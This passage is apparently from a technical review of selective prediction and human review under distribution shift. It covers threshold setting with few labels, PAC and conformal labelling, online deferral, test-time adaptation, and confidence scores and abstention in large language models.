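Margin sampling is the best of the three methods if mistakes carry no penalty, and the worst once they do. Threshold-oriented sampling usually does better, but random selection clearly beats it here at k = 4.

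The case against margin sampling is weaker with better inputs. With the output of MPNet, a pretrained language model, as input instead of word frequencies, margin sampling beat random selection on DBPedia at k = 2 and k = 4, and lost only at k = 8, by 0.452 to 0.513.

Chen and colleagues' results also favour margin sampling under a strict threshold, at least with enough labels. On the house numbers, ensembles with margin sampling had clearly higher coverage than those with random selection at 1,000 labels, but slightly lower coverage at 100. The amount of training may explain much of the disagreement. A model trained on only a few examples is rarely confident enough to pass a strict threshold, and labelling its most uncertain cases may do little to change that.

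Threshold-oriented sampling has another weakness under distribution shift, because both the threshold and the choice of cases rely on well-calibrated confidence. The 2023 experiments used logistic regression, partly because it tends to be well calibrated, with training and test texts from the same datasets.

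## How can the confidence threshold be set with few labels?

A safe way to set the threshold is to have people label a random sample of the target cases after training is finished. The operator then lowers the threshold only as long as a cautious estimate of the error stays acceptable. A few hundred labels can be enough, but they must be separate from the training labels.

Chen and colleagues set their thresholds using every test label rather than a small sample. With only a few labels, a threshold may look good by chance. Suppose the model is right on 88% of the cases above some threshold. If people check 100 of those cases at random, the model will still get at least 90 right about one time in three. Trying several thresholds and keeping the best makes a chance result like this more likely.

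Low coverage makes the problem worse, because only labelled cases above the threshold help measure selective accuracy. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives a bound for a fixed threshold with n labelled cases above it. The measured error differs from the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Measuring the error to within 5 percentage points with 95% probability therefore takes 738 labelled cases above the threshold. At 10% coverage, people would have to label about 7,400 random cases to get that many. The bound holds for any error rate, but if the true error is near 10%, about 140 labelled cases above the threshold are enough.

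### Labels chosen for being uncertain

Training labels from active learning can't simply replace the random sample. Suppose a model is wrong on 120 of 1,000 cases, and people label 100 cases, most of them uncertain ones:

| Cases | Number | Model's errors | Labelled | Errors found | Chance of being labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 800 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 80 | 80 | 32 | 0.4 |

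The true error rate is 12%, but the model is wrong on 33 of the 100 labelled cases. Dividing each error by its case's chance of being labelled corrects for this. The one confident error then counts as 40 errors and each of the 32 uncertain ones as 2.5, so the estimate is (40 + 32 × 2.5) ÷ 1,000 = 12%.

The corrected estimate is right on average, but it can vary a lot from sample to sample. This sample contains only 20 confident cases, the ones that matter most for the threshold. If they had included no errors, the estimate would have been 8%, and with two errors it would have been 16%. Its standard error is about 4 points, compared with 3.2 for 100 labels drawn evenly from the whole batch.

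The bias from choosing which cases to label can't be corrected if some cases have no chance of being chosen. ASPEST always asks people to label the cases with the smallest margins, so its training labels can't be used to estimate how often the model is wrong on the cases where it is most confident.

### PAC labelling

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents PAC labelling, a method that uses a random sample to guarantee a limit on labelling errors. It starts with a fixed batch of n cases that a model has already answered, and returns a label for every case, some from the model and some from experts. If the experts are always right, then with probability at least 1 − α, at most a share ε of these labels are wrong.

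For each threshold τ, let L(τ) be the error that would remain in the batch if experts labelled everything below τ:

L(τ) = (number of cases with g(x) ≥ τ and a wrong answer) ÷ n

The method works as follows:

1. Draw m cases at random from the batch. An expert labels each one with a known probability π, which can be 1.
2. For each threshold, estimate L(τ) by counting every error above it as 1/π errors and dividing the total by m. Add a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound.
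3. Go down the cases from most to least confident, and stop at the first one where the bound exceeds ε.
4. Have experts label that case and all the less confident ones. Keep the model's answers for the rest, except where the sample has already provided an expert label.

The simplest margin uses the normal approximation. If π = 1 and a share p of the sample consists of errors above the threshold, the upper bound at 95% confidence is

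p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

With 500 labels and a tolerance of 5%, a threshold passes with at most 18 errors, an observed error rate of 3.6%. The bound is then 3.60% + 1.37% = 4.97%, while 19 errors would raise it to 3.80% + 1.41% = 5.21%. A sample of 100 labels would allow only two errors (2%), and 2,000 labels would allow 85 (4.25%). A larger sample lets the model answer more cases, but with diminishing returns.

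The normal approximation allows slightly too many errors. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 500 would contain 18 or fewer errors 8.6% of the time, which exceeds the 5% risk the user accepted. Rabanser and Papernot recommend stricter bounds such as Clopper–Pearson, which uses exact binomial probabilities and would allow only 16 errors.

Checking thousands of thresholds on the same sample normally requires a correction, because some of the bounds will fail by chance. PAC labelling doesn't need one, because the true error L(τ) can only stay the same or grow as the threshold falls. Let τ* be the first threshold, going down, at which L(τ) exceeds ε. The method leaves too many errors only if it continues past τ*. It can do that only if the bound at τ* is too low, which happens with probability at most α.

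The guarantee also holds under distribution shift. The only randomness in the proof is the choice of cases for experts to label, and those cases come from the target batch. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training data or the quality of its confidence score. If shift has made the score unreliable, the bound exceeds ε early and more cases go to experts. The guarantee would hold even after the change in the definition of high blood pressure, as long as the experts used the new definition. However, it covers only the sampled batch, so a changing stream needs new labels on randomly chosen cases, as in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026).

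Candès and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with ε and α both at 5%, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. GPT-4o labelled the texts and stated its own confidence, and the image classifier ResNet-152 labelled the photographs. The saving is the share of cases that no expert had to label. The last column shows the error rate that 95% of the runs did not exceed.

| Dataset | Error with model labels only | Expert labels saved | Error with PAC labelling |
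|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet v2 | 35.3% | 39.1% | 4.7% |

ImageNet v2 is a newer collection of photographs in the same classes as ImageNet. The classifier made far more mistakes on it than on the original images, but the error with PAC labelling stayed the same. Because of the shift, the method saved less human labelling.

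These results use a more conservative bound than the normal approximation. The normal approximation increased the savings by up to 4 points but raised the errors in the last column to between 5.1% and 5.9%.

A fixed threshold was less reliable than PAC labelling. Accepting every answer with a confidence above 90% left errors in 10.1% of the headlines and 7.1% of the misinformation dataset. A threshold of 95% kept the error below 5% on every dataset but saved only 2.7% of the labels on misinformation. On both image datasets, the 90% threshold met the target and saved slightly more labels than PAC labelling did, but a user without labels couldn't have known that it would.

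Choosing a better model can matter more than using a better bound. On political bias, a system that learned to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the saving from 14% to 42%, though it needed a small set of labelled articles for training. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds, so that a cheap model answers the easiest cases, a slower reasoning model answers the next easiest, and people label the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut costs by 78.5% compared with having experts label everything, with an error below 5%.

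### Errors among the accepted answers

Like PQ learning, PAC labelling limits mistakes to a share ε of all cases, so at coverage c, up to ε/c of the accepted answers can be wrong. In the political-bias test, where c was about 14%, the guarantee would allow up to 36% of accepted answers to be wrong. That is acceptable if only the quality of the finished dataset matters, but not if someone has to rely on each answer.

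The gap also appears in practice. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran PAC labelling on ImageNet with the CLIP model and a 5% error target. On average, 12.9% of the accepted labels were wrong, at about 37% coverage.

The error among accepted answers is harder to control because it can fall as well as rise when the threshold is lowered. In the earlier example with ten images, it fell from 25% after four answers to 14% after seven. PAC labelling's argument about a single critical threshold therefore does not apply. One solution is to choose, say, ten thresholds in advance and test each at 99.5% confidence, so that the chance that any test is wrong is at most 5%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bounds the error by measuring how sensitive the chosen threshold is to the labelled sample.

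Huang and colleagues propose Conformal Labeling, which controls the expected share of wrong labels among those it accepts. People label a random calibration sample to identify the model's mistakes in it. Each new case then gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of those mistakes that had higher confidence than the new case. A small p-value means the model's confidence is higher for the new case than for nearly all of those mistakes.

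Suppose the model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 calibration cases, and there are 10,000 new cases. About 2,000 of the new answers should be wrong, and about a tenth of those, or 200, should have a p-value of at most 0.1. If 4,000 new cases have p-values of at most 0.1, accepting them all would give an error rate of about 200 ÷ 4,000 = 5%. Conformal Labeling accepts as many cases as it can while keeping this estimated error rate within the target.

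With 1,000 calibration labels and a 10% error target, the method accepted 73% of ImageNet labels from one classifier, and 10.0% of the accepted labels were wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's older method, which aims to keep the error below the target with a chosen probability, accepted 66%, of which 7.7% were wrong.

Conformal Labeling accepts more because its guarantee holds only on average over many samples. In 1,000 repetitions on a set of exam questions, the error exceeded the 10% target in 48% of runs. In 90% of runs, the error was at most 11.4% with 1,000 calibration labels and at most 13.9% with 100. Someone who will run the method only once and can't exceed the target should choose a stricter method or a lower target.

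The calibration sample must also come from the target data. When Huang and colleagues calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images and tested on artificially brightened ones, the error rose to nearly 12%, above the 10% target. The excess is fairly small, but a change in brightness is only one kind of shift.

The error for one group can also exceed the target when the overall error does not, as happened with the machine learning subject in the exam questions. Calibrating each subject separately fixed this, but it requires enough labels in every subject.

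### Dividing a budget between training and validation

Each label used to check the model is one fewer for improving it. *How to Allocate your Label Budget?* (Perini, Giannuzzi and Davis, 2023) proposes BALLAD, a method for dividing labels between these uses when detecting anomalies, such as machine faults. It starts with one small batch of labels for training and another for validation. Each later batch goes to whichever use changed the detector's output more when it last received labels. The training labels go to cases near the decision boundary.

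Perini and colleagues tested BALLAD on 18 datasets, with a total label budget equal to 30% of the training set. The penalty was 1 for a mistake and, for an abstention, equal to the share of cases that were anomalies. BALLAD's average penalty per case was 0.043, compared with 0.055 when all the labels went to training and 0.054 when they all went to validation.

Using every label for training did about as well as BALLAD or better on five datasets, where the detector was already accurate and fairly certain. Using every label for validation did best on three, where the detector was poor and couldn't learn from the training labels. It also did best with budgets above 15% when the penalty for a false alarm was increased tenfold. The detector then raised too many false alarms, and abstaining on those cases reduced the total penalty more than further training did.

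A weakness of BALLAD's rule is that a large change in the detector's output isn't necessarily an improvement. The exact division of labels between training and setting the threshold may matter less than having some for each. A second version of BALLAD chose training labels in 93% of rounds, compared with 63% for the main version, but both had an average cost of about 0.043. The strategy that collected all its labels for training had to set its threshold with biased labels, which may explain much of its higher cost. The comparison didn't include a fixed division, such as half for each, and the tests involved no deliberate distribution shift.

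Labels can also be more useful for assessing a model than for retraining it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the shift only turns a fixed share of the target labels into random errors. A few labels are enough to estimate the model's new accuracy, which is the same for all inputs, but retraining a flexible model on them could make it fit the errors and become overconfident.

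### Using the same labels twice

A guarantee no longer holds if the model was also trained on the labels used to check it. A large network can memorise 500 labelled cases and get them all right. The normal approximation then gives an error bound of zero at every threshold, so the model would answer every case, even if it were wrong on 20% of other cases. The proof for HyPAC assumes that the models are fixed and that the calibration sample is independent of the test cases.

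Choosing between models on one validation sample causes a milder version of the same problem. If an operator retrains the model whenever it fails the check and retests it on the same sample, ten attempts with a 5% risk each can carry a total risk of up to 50%. Testing each attempt at 99.5% confidence would keep the total risk to at most 5%.

The simplest solution is to fix the model and its confidence score before drawing the validation sample. Afterwards, the labels can replace the model's answers on those cases and help train a model for the next batch. If the model later defers 40% of cases, people would have had to label about 200 of 500 random validation cases anyway, so the sample adds only about 300 labels to the total.

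Cross-validation makes better use of a small set of labels. It divides them into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Rabanser and Papernot recommend averaging the thresholds from these rounds, which makes the choice less dependent on any one validation set. But a model trained on all the labels differs from the models that produced those thresholds, so averaging them doesn't restore a formal guarantee.

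### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate accuracy on the target data without new labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC uses labelled source data to choose a confidence cut-off so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target cases above the same cut-off. For example, if the model is 90% accurate on source data and 90% of source cases have a confidence above 0.7, the cut-off is 0.7. If only 75% of target cases are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

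The table compares two ways to estimate accuracy. One is a version of ATC that measures confidence by entropy, and the other averages the softmax confidence. The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Other digit datasets, including SVHN, for a model trained on MNIST | 14.8 | 3.5 |
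| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Familiar classes of objects, but with new kinds in each class | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last row shows the worst of four such tests, across which ATC's average error ranged from 7 to 18 points. Even an error of 3 points matters when the target accuracy is 90%. These figures also concern accuracy over all cases, whereas setting a threshold requires knowing the accuracy on the cases above it.

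Garg and colleagues proved that no method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can work for every kind of shift. The same unlabelled data can result from covariate shift or from label shift, with different error rates, so any estimate relies on an assumption about what changed. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), these methods commonly assume covariate shift. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that a perfect method for estimating accuracy could be used to calibrate the model's confidence on the target data, and vice versa, so estimating accuracy does not avoid the problem of unreliable confidence.

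Newer methods have the same limitation. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each predicted class, because models trained mostly on a few common classes tend to be overconfident about those and underconfident about rare ones. On three image tasks, this reduced the average error of the accuracy estimates from 6.6 to 5.8 points. When the target data contained only the two rarest classes, the error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

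A labelled sample avoids these assumptions, but checking every class separately can require many labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that return a set of possible labels for each case. To reach a precision of ε in each of K classes, a sample needs on the order of K ln K ÷ ε² labels. For ten classes and a precision of 5 percentage points, that is about 9,200, ignoring constants.

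Accuracy estimates made without labels are more useful as a warning than for setting a threshold. A fall in estimated accuracy is a good reason to label a new random sample. But the estimate can rise while the model gets worse. In the earlier example, where a laboratory's new instrument adds 3 to every reading, the model's accuracy falls from 84% to 51%. Its confidence rises, so ATC would estimate an accuracy of 98%.

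## What changes when data keep arriving and reviewers are slow or mistaken?

When data keep arriving, the system has to answer, defer or request a label for each case as it comes in, and it usually gets labels only for the cases it passes to people. Confident mistakes can therefore go unnoticed indefinitely unless people check some accepted answers at random. Slow reviewers delay corrections, and reviewers' own mistakes limit how accurate the final answers can be.

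With a fixed batch, ASPEST can compare all the cases before people label any, and it can revise its answers until the last round. In a stream, a more useful case may arrive later, so the system needs a rule for dividing its label budget over time. It also can't revise an answer after someone has acted on it.

### Mistakes that never reach a reviewer

Most such systems get one-sided feedback. If the model defers, a person supplies the label, but if it answers, nobody checks.

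Suppose a model receives 1,000 forms a day, answers 800 and defers 200 to reviewers. One supplier then changes the layout of its form, and the model starts to misread 40 forms a day with a confidence of 0.98, well above the threshold for answering. Reviewers still see the same kinds of form, and the model does as well on those as before. Retraining on the reviewers' labels won't fix the problem, because none of the labeled forms have the new layout. Uncertainty sampling won't find the misread forms either, because it selects the forms the model is least confident about.

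Suppose the system also sends reviewers a random 2% of the accepted forms, or 16 a day. Reviewers have a 1 in 50 chance of seeing each misread form, so on average they find the first one after about 50 have arrived, which takes a little over a day. If the new layout caused only four mistakes a day, finding the first would take nearly two weeks, but the model would still have made about 50 mistakes by then.

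A single mistake may look like an ordinary error. If the model normally gets 1% of accepted forms wrong, the new layout raises this to about 6%. If reviewers check 80 forms over five days, they have a 71% chance of finding at least four mistakes at the higher rate and a less than 1% chance at the normal rate.

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The algorithm keeps every classifier that has no observed mistakes. If they all agree on a case, it follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with probability p to get a label, and otherwise gives one of their answers. Over T cases this adds about pT abstentions, and each faulty classifier makes on the order of 1/p mistakes before a label exposes it. With 100 classifiers, a million cases and p = 1%, the guarantee allows about 10,000 extra abstentions and 10,000 mistakes, ignoring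 constants and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can make both numbers grow more slowly with T.

The algorithm makes no random checks where the remaining classifiers agree. This is safe in theory, assuming one of them never makes a mistake on the whole stream. An operator facing distribution shift can't rely on that assumption, so they should randomly check those cases too. The same problem arises with language models. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early overestimate of accuracy can cut off the labels that would correct it.

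### Requesting labels near the threshold

Shah and Manwani (2020), in *Online Active Learning of Reject Option Classifiers*, developed a method that learns a classifier and its threshold together from a stream. It computes a score f(x) for each case, which is a weighted sum of the inputs in the simplest version. It answers +1 if the score is above ρ and −1 if it is below −ρ, and abstains in between. It requests a label only when

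ρ − 1 ≤ |f(x)| ≤ ρ + 1

With ρ = 2, a case with a score of 2.5 gets both an answer and a label request. A case with a score of 0.5 gets neither, because it is in the middle of the abstention range, where a label wouldn't change the classifier. A case with a score of 5 gets an answer but no request.

Each label adjusts both the weights and ρ. Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0.2 for an abstention. Then ρ falls by 0.2 times the step size if the sign of the score was right, and rises by 0.8 times the step size if it was wrong. As long as ρ is at least 1, it therefore stays steady on average when 80% of the signs are right, which matches the cut-off in Chow's rule.

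The method's guarantees limit the number of abstentions and mistakes only among the cases it requested labels for. A new kind of mistake with a score of 5 doesn't count towards either limit. The limits stay fixed as the stream grows only if some classifier of the same form separates the two classes with a margin. Otherwise they grow with the total loss of the best fixed classifier, which could be large if the labelling rule changed partway through.

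A second version requests labels at random, with a probability that is highest at the threshold and never reaches zero. With the steepness in the paper's example, the probability is 100% at a score of 2, 42% at 3 and 1% at 5. At a score of 8 it is about 1 in 40,000, so very confident mistakes would still be hard to find. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) presents a stricter method. If the input distribution is sufficiently regular, the method keeps the error rate below a chosen target throughout the stream while limiting the penalty for abstaining.

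### Updating a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using the unlabelled cases it receives. The usual method takes a batch of images and adjusts the model so that, for each image, it puts more of its probability on one class. Over a long stream, this can make the model worse, because it trains on its own mistakes. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gui, Li and Ji, 2024) proposes correcting the model with human labels for a limited number of cases from the stream.

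In *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang and Ding (2025) reduced the number of labels to at most one per batch. Their method, EATTA, adds slight noise to each image's features and requests a label for the image where this most changes the probability of the predicted class. They argue that the most uncertain images are often too hard to learn from in a single training step.

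*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) also chooses which batches get a label. It counts the confident predictions in each batch and requests a label if the count is high compared with recent batches, on the theory that a partly adapted model makes better use of a correction. Within the batch, it picks the image on which the model's predicted probabilities differ most from those of a slowly updated copy of the model. It adjusts how selective it is to stay within budget. If the plan is to label half of all batches and it has labelled 60 of the first 100, it requests labels only for batches in the top 30% until the labelled share is back to half.

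The table shows error rates on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs. The model processed the images in batches of 64, one kind of damage at a time, for 15 kinds in total.

| Method | Labels per batch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 82.0% |
| Best adaptation method without labels | 0 | 56.9% |
| SimATTA (Gui, Li and Ji's method) | 3 | 54.8% |
| EATTA, in its own paper | 1 | 53.8% |
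| EATTA, in the WISE-ATTA paper | 1 | 54.6% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% |

Most of the improvement came from adaptation without labels. The two EATTA results differ from each other by about as much as the competing methods do, so the order of the last few rows is uncertain.

Labels helped more on a set of 50,000 sketches. With a vision transformer, WISE-ATTA's error fell from 66.8% without labels to 59.1% with a label in a fifth of the batches. About 156 labels therefore prevented roughly 3,800 mistakes, or about 25 per label, compared with one per label if each had only replaced a wrong answer.

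These models give an answer for every image, and the comparisons measure accuracy on all of them. The effect on selective prediction could be worse, because this kind of adaptation can raise confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. Adaptation also changes the model after every batch, so a threshold that was safe before an update may not be safe after it. An operator who needs a guarantee could update the model less often and draw a new validation sample after each update.

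### Asking only whether an answer is right

Reviewers can often check an answer faster than they can choose a label from a long list. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements by Joshi and colleagues (2010), in which people took 11.7 seconds to assign an image to one of 50 classes and were wrong 12.7% of the time. They took 1.6 seconds to decide whether two images belonged to the same class and were wrong 0.8% of the time. Checking a model's answer is a slightly different task, but it should also be quick.

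In BiTTA, a method from Lee and colleagues, a reviewer marks the model's answers right or wrong on three images in each batch of 64, the ones on which the model is least confident. Training then raises the probability of answers marked right and lowers the probability of those marked wrong. BiTTA also trains on unlabelled images whose predicted class stays the same when the model's predictions are averaged over several runs, each with random parts of the network switched off.

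On damaged CIFAR-10 images, BiTTA was 87.2% accurate. The best competing method was 83.8% accurate when given the same number of verdicts on randomly chosen images. BiTTA was 82.6% accurate using only the unlabelled images and 58.9% accurate using only the verdicts, which is barely better than the 57.2% without adaptation. On two harder datasets, BiTTA beat the best competitor by between one and two percentage points.

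When there are many classes, a reviewer's verdict of "wrong" rules out one class without identifying the correct one, so it is less informative for training than the correct label. It is still enough for setting a threshold, because methods such as PAC labelling only need a count of the model's mistakes.

### When reviewers fall behind

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study what happens when deferred cases have to wait. They cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. With fixed thresholds, the queue can grow too long at busy times, while at quiet times the system may not send reviewers posts they could have checked.

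Their algorithm sends a post for review if the expected harm that a review would prevent outweighs the delay it would cause for other posts. It estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so it sends fewer posts for review as the queue grows. It also keeps a priority place for one post whose label would help it classify later posts of the same type. Without that place, the algorithm could keep misclassifying a type of post because it had too few labels for that type. The analysis assumes that reviewers are always right.

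Late labels can even damage a model that adapts continuously. Huzaifa and colleagues delayed the labels in their tests and supplied an average of one label for every two batches. The table gives the error on the sketches.

| Delay in batches | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| 50 | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| 100 | 71.9% | 65.2% |
| 200 | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The vision transformer's error was 66.8% without any labels, so labels that arrived 50 batches late were useless to it, and longer delays seriously harmed its accuracy. The older ResNet-50 network was hardly affected. A delay of 200 batches is 12,800 images, which a busy website could receive before a reviewer had looked at the first. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest giving older labels less weight.

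### Is the reviewer more likely to be right?

A confidence threshold takes no account of how good the reviewer is. Learning to defer compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the system makes the fewest mistakes if it defers only when

p ≤ q

where p is the probability of the most likely label and q is the probability that the expert is right about this case. If a review costs c times as much as a mistake, the rule becomes p ≤ q − c. With a perfect expert, q = 1 and this is Chow's rule again.

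Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer on each of two X-rays, one with an unusual shadow and one that is badly blurred. If a radiologist is right 97% of the time about such shadows but only 70% of the time about blurred images, the system should defer the first X-ray to the radiologist and answer the second itself, whereas a confidence threshold of 0.9 would defer both.

Mozannar and Sontag train one network to either classify a case or defer to an expert, by adding "defer" as an extra class. They need the correct label and the expert's answer for each training example. Training raises the probability of the correct label, and also that of "defer" if the expert was right. This allows a small network to be fitted mainly to the cases that the expert finds difficult. But distribution shift can change the expert's accuracy as well as the model's. A new scanner might reduce the radiologist's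 accuracy as much as the model's, or not at all, and we can't tell which from the old scanner's records.

### Several reviewers

Reviewers also work shifts, get tired and leave. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows both the available experts and their accuracy to change during the stream. Its algorithm sometimes chooses at random between answering and deferring to each available expert, so that it keeps learning about all the options. Its extra loss per case, compared with the best fixed linear rule, shrinks by a factor of ten when the stream becomes a thousand times longer. However, the algorithm is told whether the chosen answer was right even when the model gave it, so with one-sided feedback someone would have to check the model's answers.

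Learning who is good at what can be expensive in itself, because standard training needs every expert's answer to every example. With five experts and 10,000 examples, that is 50,000 answers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, ask at most one expert per example, so here they would need no more than 10,000. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one expert at random.
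2. Look at all the routing rules that still fit the data well, and find how far they disagree about this expert on this example.
3. Ask the expert with a probability equal to that disagreement.
4. Give the answer a weight of one divided by its overall chance of being collected. With five experts and a 50% chance of asking, the weight is 10.

In experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the expert queries. If some routing rule is perfect and at least one expert is right on every example, the number of queries grows no faster than the square root of the number of examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many examples would then need at most about ten times as many queries. The method assumes that the correct labels are already known, so it saves expert time but doesn't reduce the cost of labelling.

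If every reviewer makes mistakes, combining their answers may work better than deferring to one of them. Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *PLACO*, describe each person by a table of how often they give each label to cases of each true class. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.7 and "deer" 0.3, and a reviewer says "deer". If this reviewer says "deer" for 90% of deer and 5% of dogs, the probability of "deer" rises to

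(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.89

If a second reviewer with the same record agreed, the probability would rise to 0.99. This calculation assumes that people's mistakes are independent once the true class is known, so 0.99 is too high if both reviewers tend to mistake the same blurred dogs for deer. PLACO predicts what each person would say before asking anyone, then asks only a subset whose expected contribution is worth the cost.

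### What wrong labels do

The accuracy of the whole system is

coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × reviewer accuracy

If the model answers 60% of cases with 98% accuracy and reviewers handle the rest with a 5% error rate, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 96.8%. Sending every case to reviewers would lower it to 95%. To reach 98% overall at this coverage, the model would have to make no mistakes, and at any lower coverage the target would be impossible.

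Reviewer errors also distort the validation sample. Suppose there are two classes, the model is wrong on 2% of accepted cases, and reviewers make independent mistakes on 5%. The reviewer and the model then disagree on 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.8% of cases, so the model's measured error is more than three times its true error. An operator with a 5% error limit would reject a threshold that meets it. A careful second review of only the disagreements would correct most of this, missing the 0.1% of cases where both were wrong. But if people and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the measured error can be too low, and a second review of disagreements won't find the shared mistakes.

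Training on a wrong human label can shift the model's answers for similar images, and self-training can then reinforce the mistake by using those answers as pseudo-labels. If people label ten images per round for ASPEST with a 5% error rate, about 40% of rounds will contain at least one wrong label. The error rate may be higher on the ambiguous images ASPEST tends to select.

Lee and colleagues tested mistaken feedback by reversing some of the right-or-wrong verdicts. BiTTA remained more accurate than SimATTA, which they attribute to BiTTA also using many unlabelled images that the model is confident about. When they replaced SimATTA's human labels with labels from GPT-4o, which were wrong 40% of the time on average, SimATTA's accuracy fell substantially. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might label much more accurately.

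## Does the combination work for large language models?

About a thousand graded answers can greatly improve a language model's confidence score, and the improvement often carries over to new subjects. This is only part of active selective prediction, because the main study of the method graded a sample of answers without actively choosing which ones. Models released in 2026 still answer many multiple-choice questions in which none of the options is correct.

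A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its answers are free text, so "Paris", "It was Paris" and "the French capital" can all be correct. A person or another model has to judge whether each answer is right, and the judge's mistakes affect the measured accuracy.

### Five ways to get a confidence score

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked where the 1900 Olympics took place. The table shows five ways to score that answer, with invented numbers.

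| Source | What happens | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.62 as the next token | 0.62 |
| Agreement | The model answers 20 times, and 14 answers mean Paris | 0.70 |
| Stated number | The model writes "Confidence: 90%" | 0.90 |
| True or false | Asked whether "Paris" is right, the model gives "true" a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.20 | 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75 |
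| Trained probe | A small network, trained on graded answers, reads the model's internal activations | 0.81 |

Token probabilities work well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In free text, different wordings of the same answer split the probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.6 and "It was Paris" has 0.3, the model is 90% sure of the city, but its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.6. Longer answers also have lower probabilities, so researchers often average over the tokens. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that this average was a poor guide to whether free-text answers were right, even for the better models they tried.

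Some companies don't reveal any token probabilities. These probabilities were unavailable for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a paper on questions about images.

Measuring agreement requires only the model's answers, but generating 20 answers takes about 20 times as much computation as generating one. Saketos and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical exam questions and found that it was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, agreement gave fairly well-calibrated confidence but ranked answers poorly. The confidence numbers that models stated were poorly calibrated but ranked answers well, which makes them the better choice for selective prediction because it depends on ranking.

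Distribution shift is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. The training data are vast and often secret, so a question that looks new may have been in them. Researchers therefore create a shift by changing something they can control, such as the subject, the format or the evidence supplied with a question. If they trained the confidence score on graded answers, those answers serve as known source data, even if the model's own training data are unknown.

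### Questions with no right answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others left out necessary information. For example, a question about a dog's dose in milligrams per kilogram didn't give the dog's weight.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were worse at abstaining than ordinary models. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The working often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning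 models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judge was a small language model that agreed with people on 88% of a sample of responses, though *TIAR* (2026), which uses the same judge, reports 82.3%. Small differences between models on this benchmark therefore mean little.

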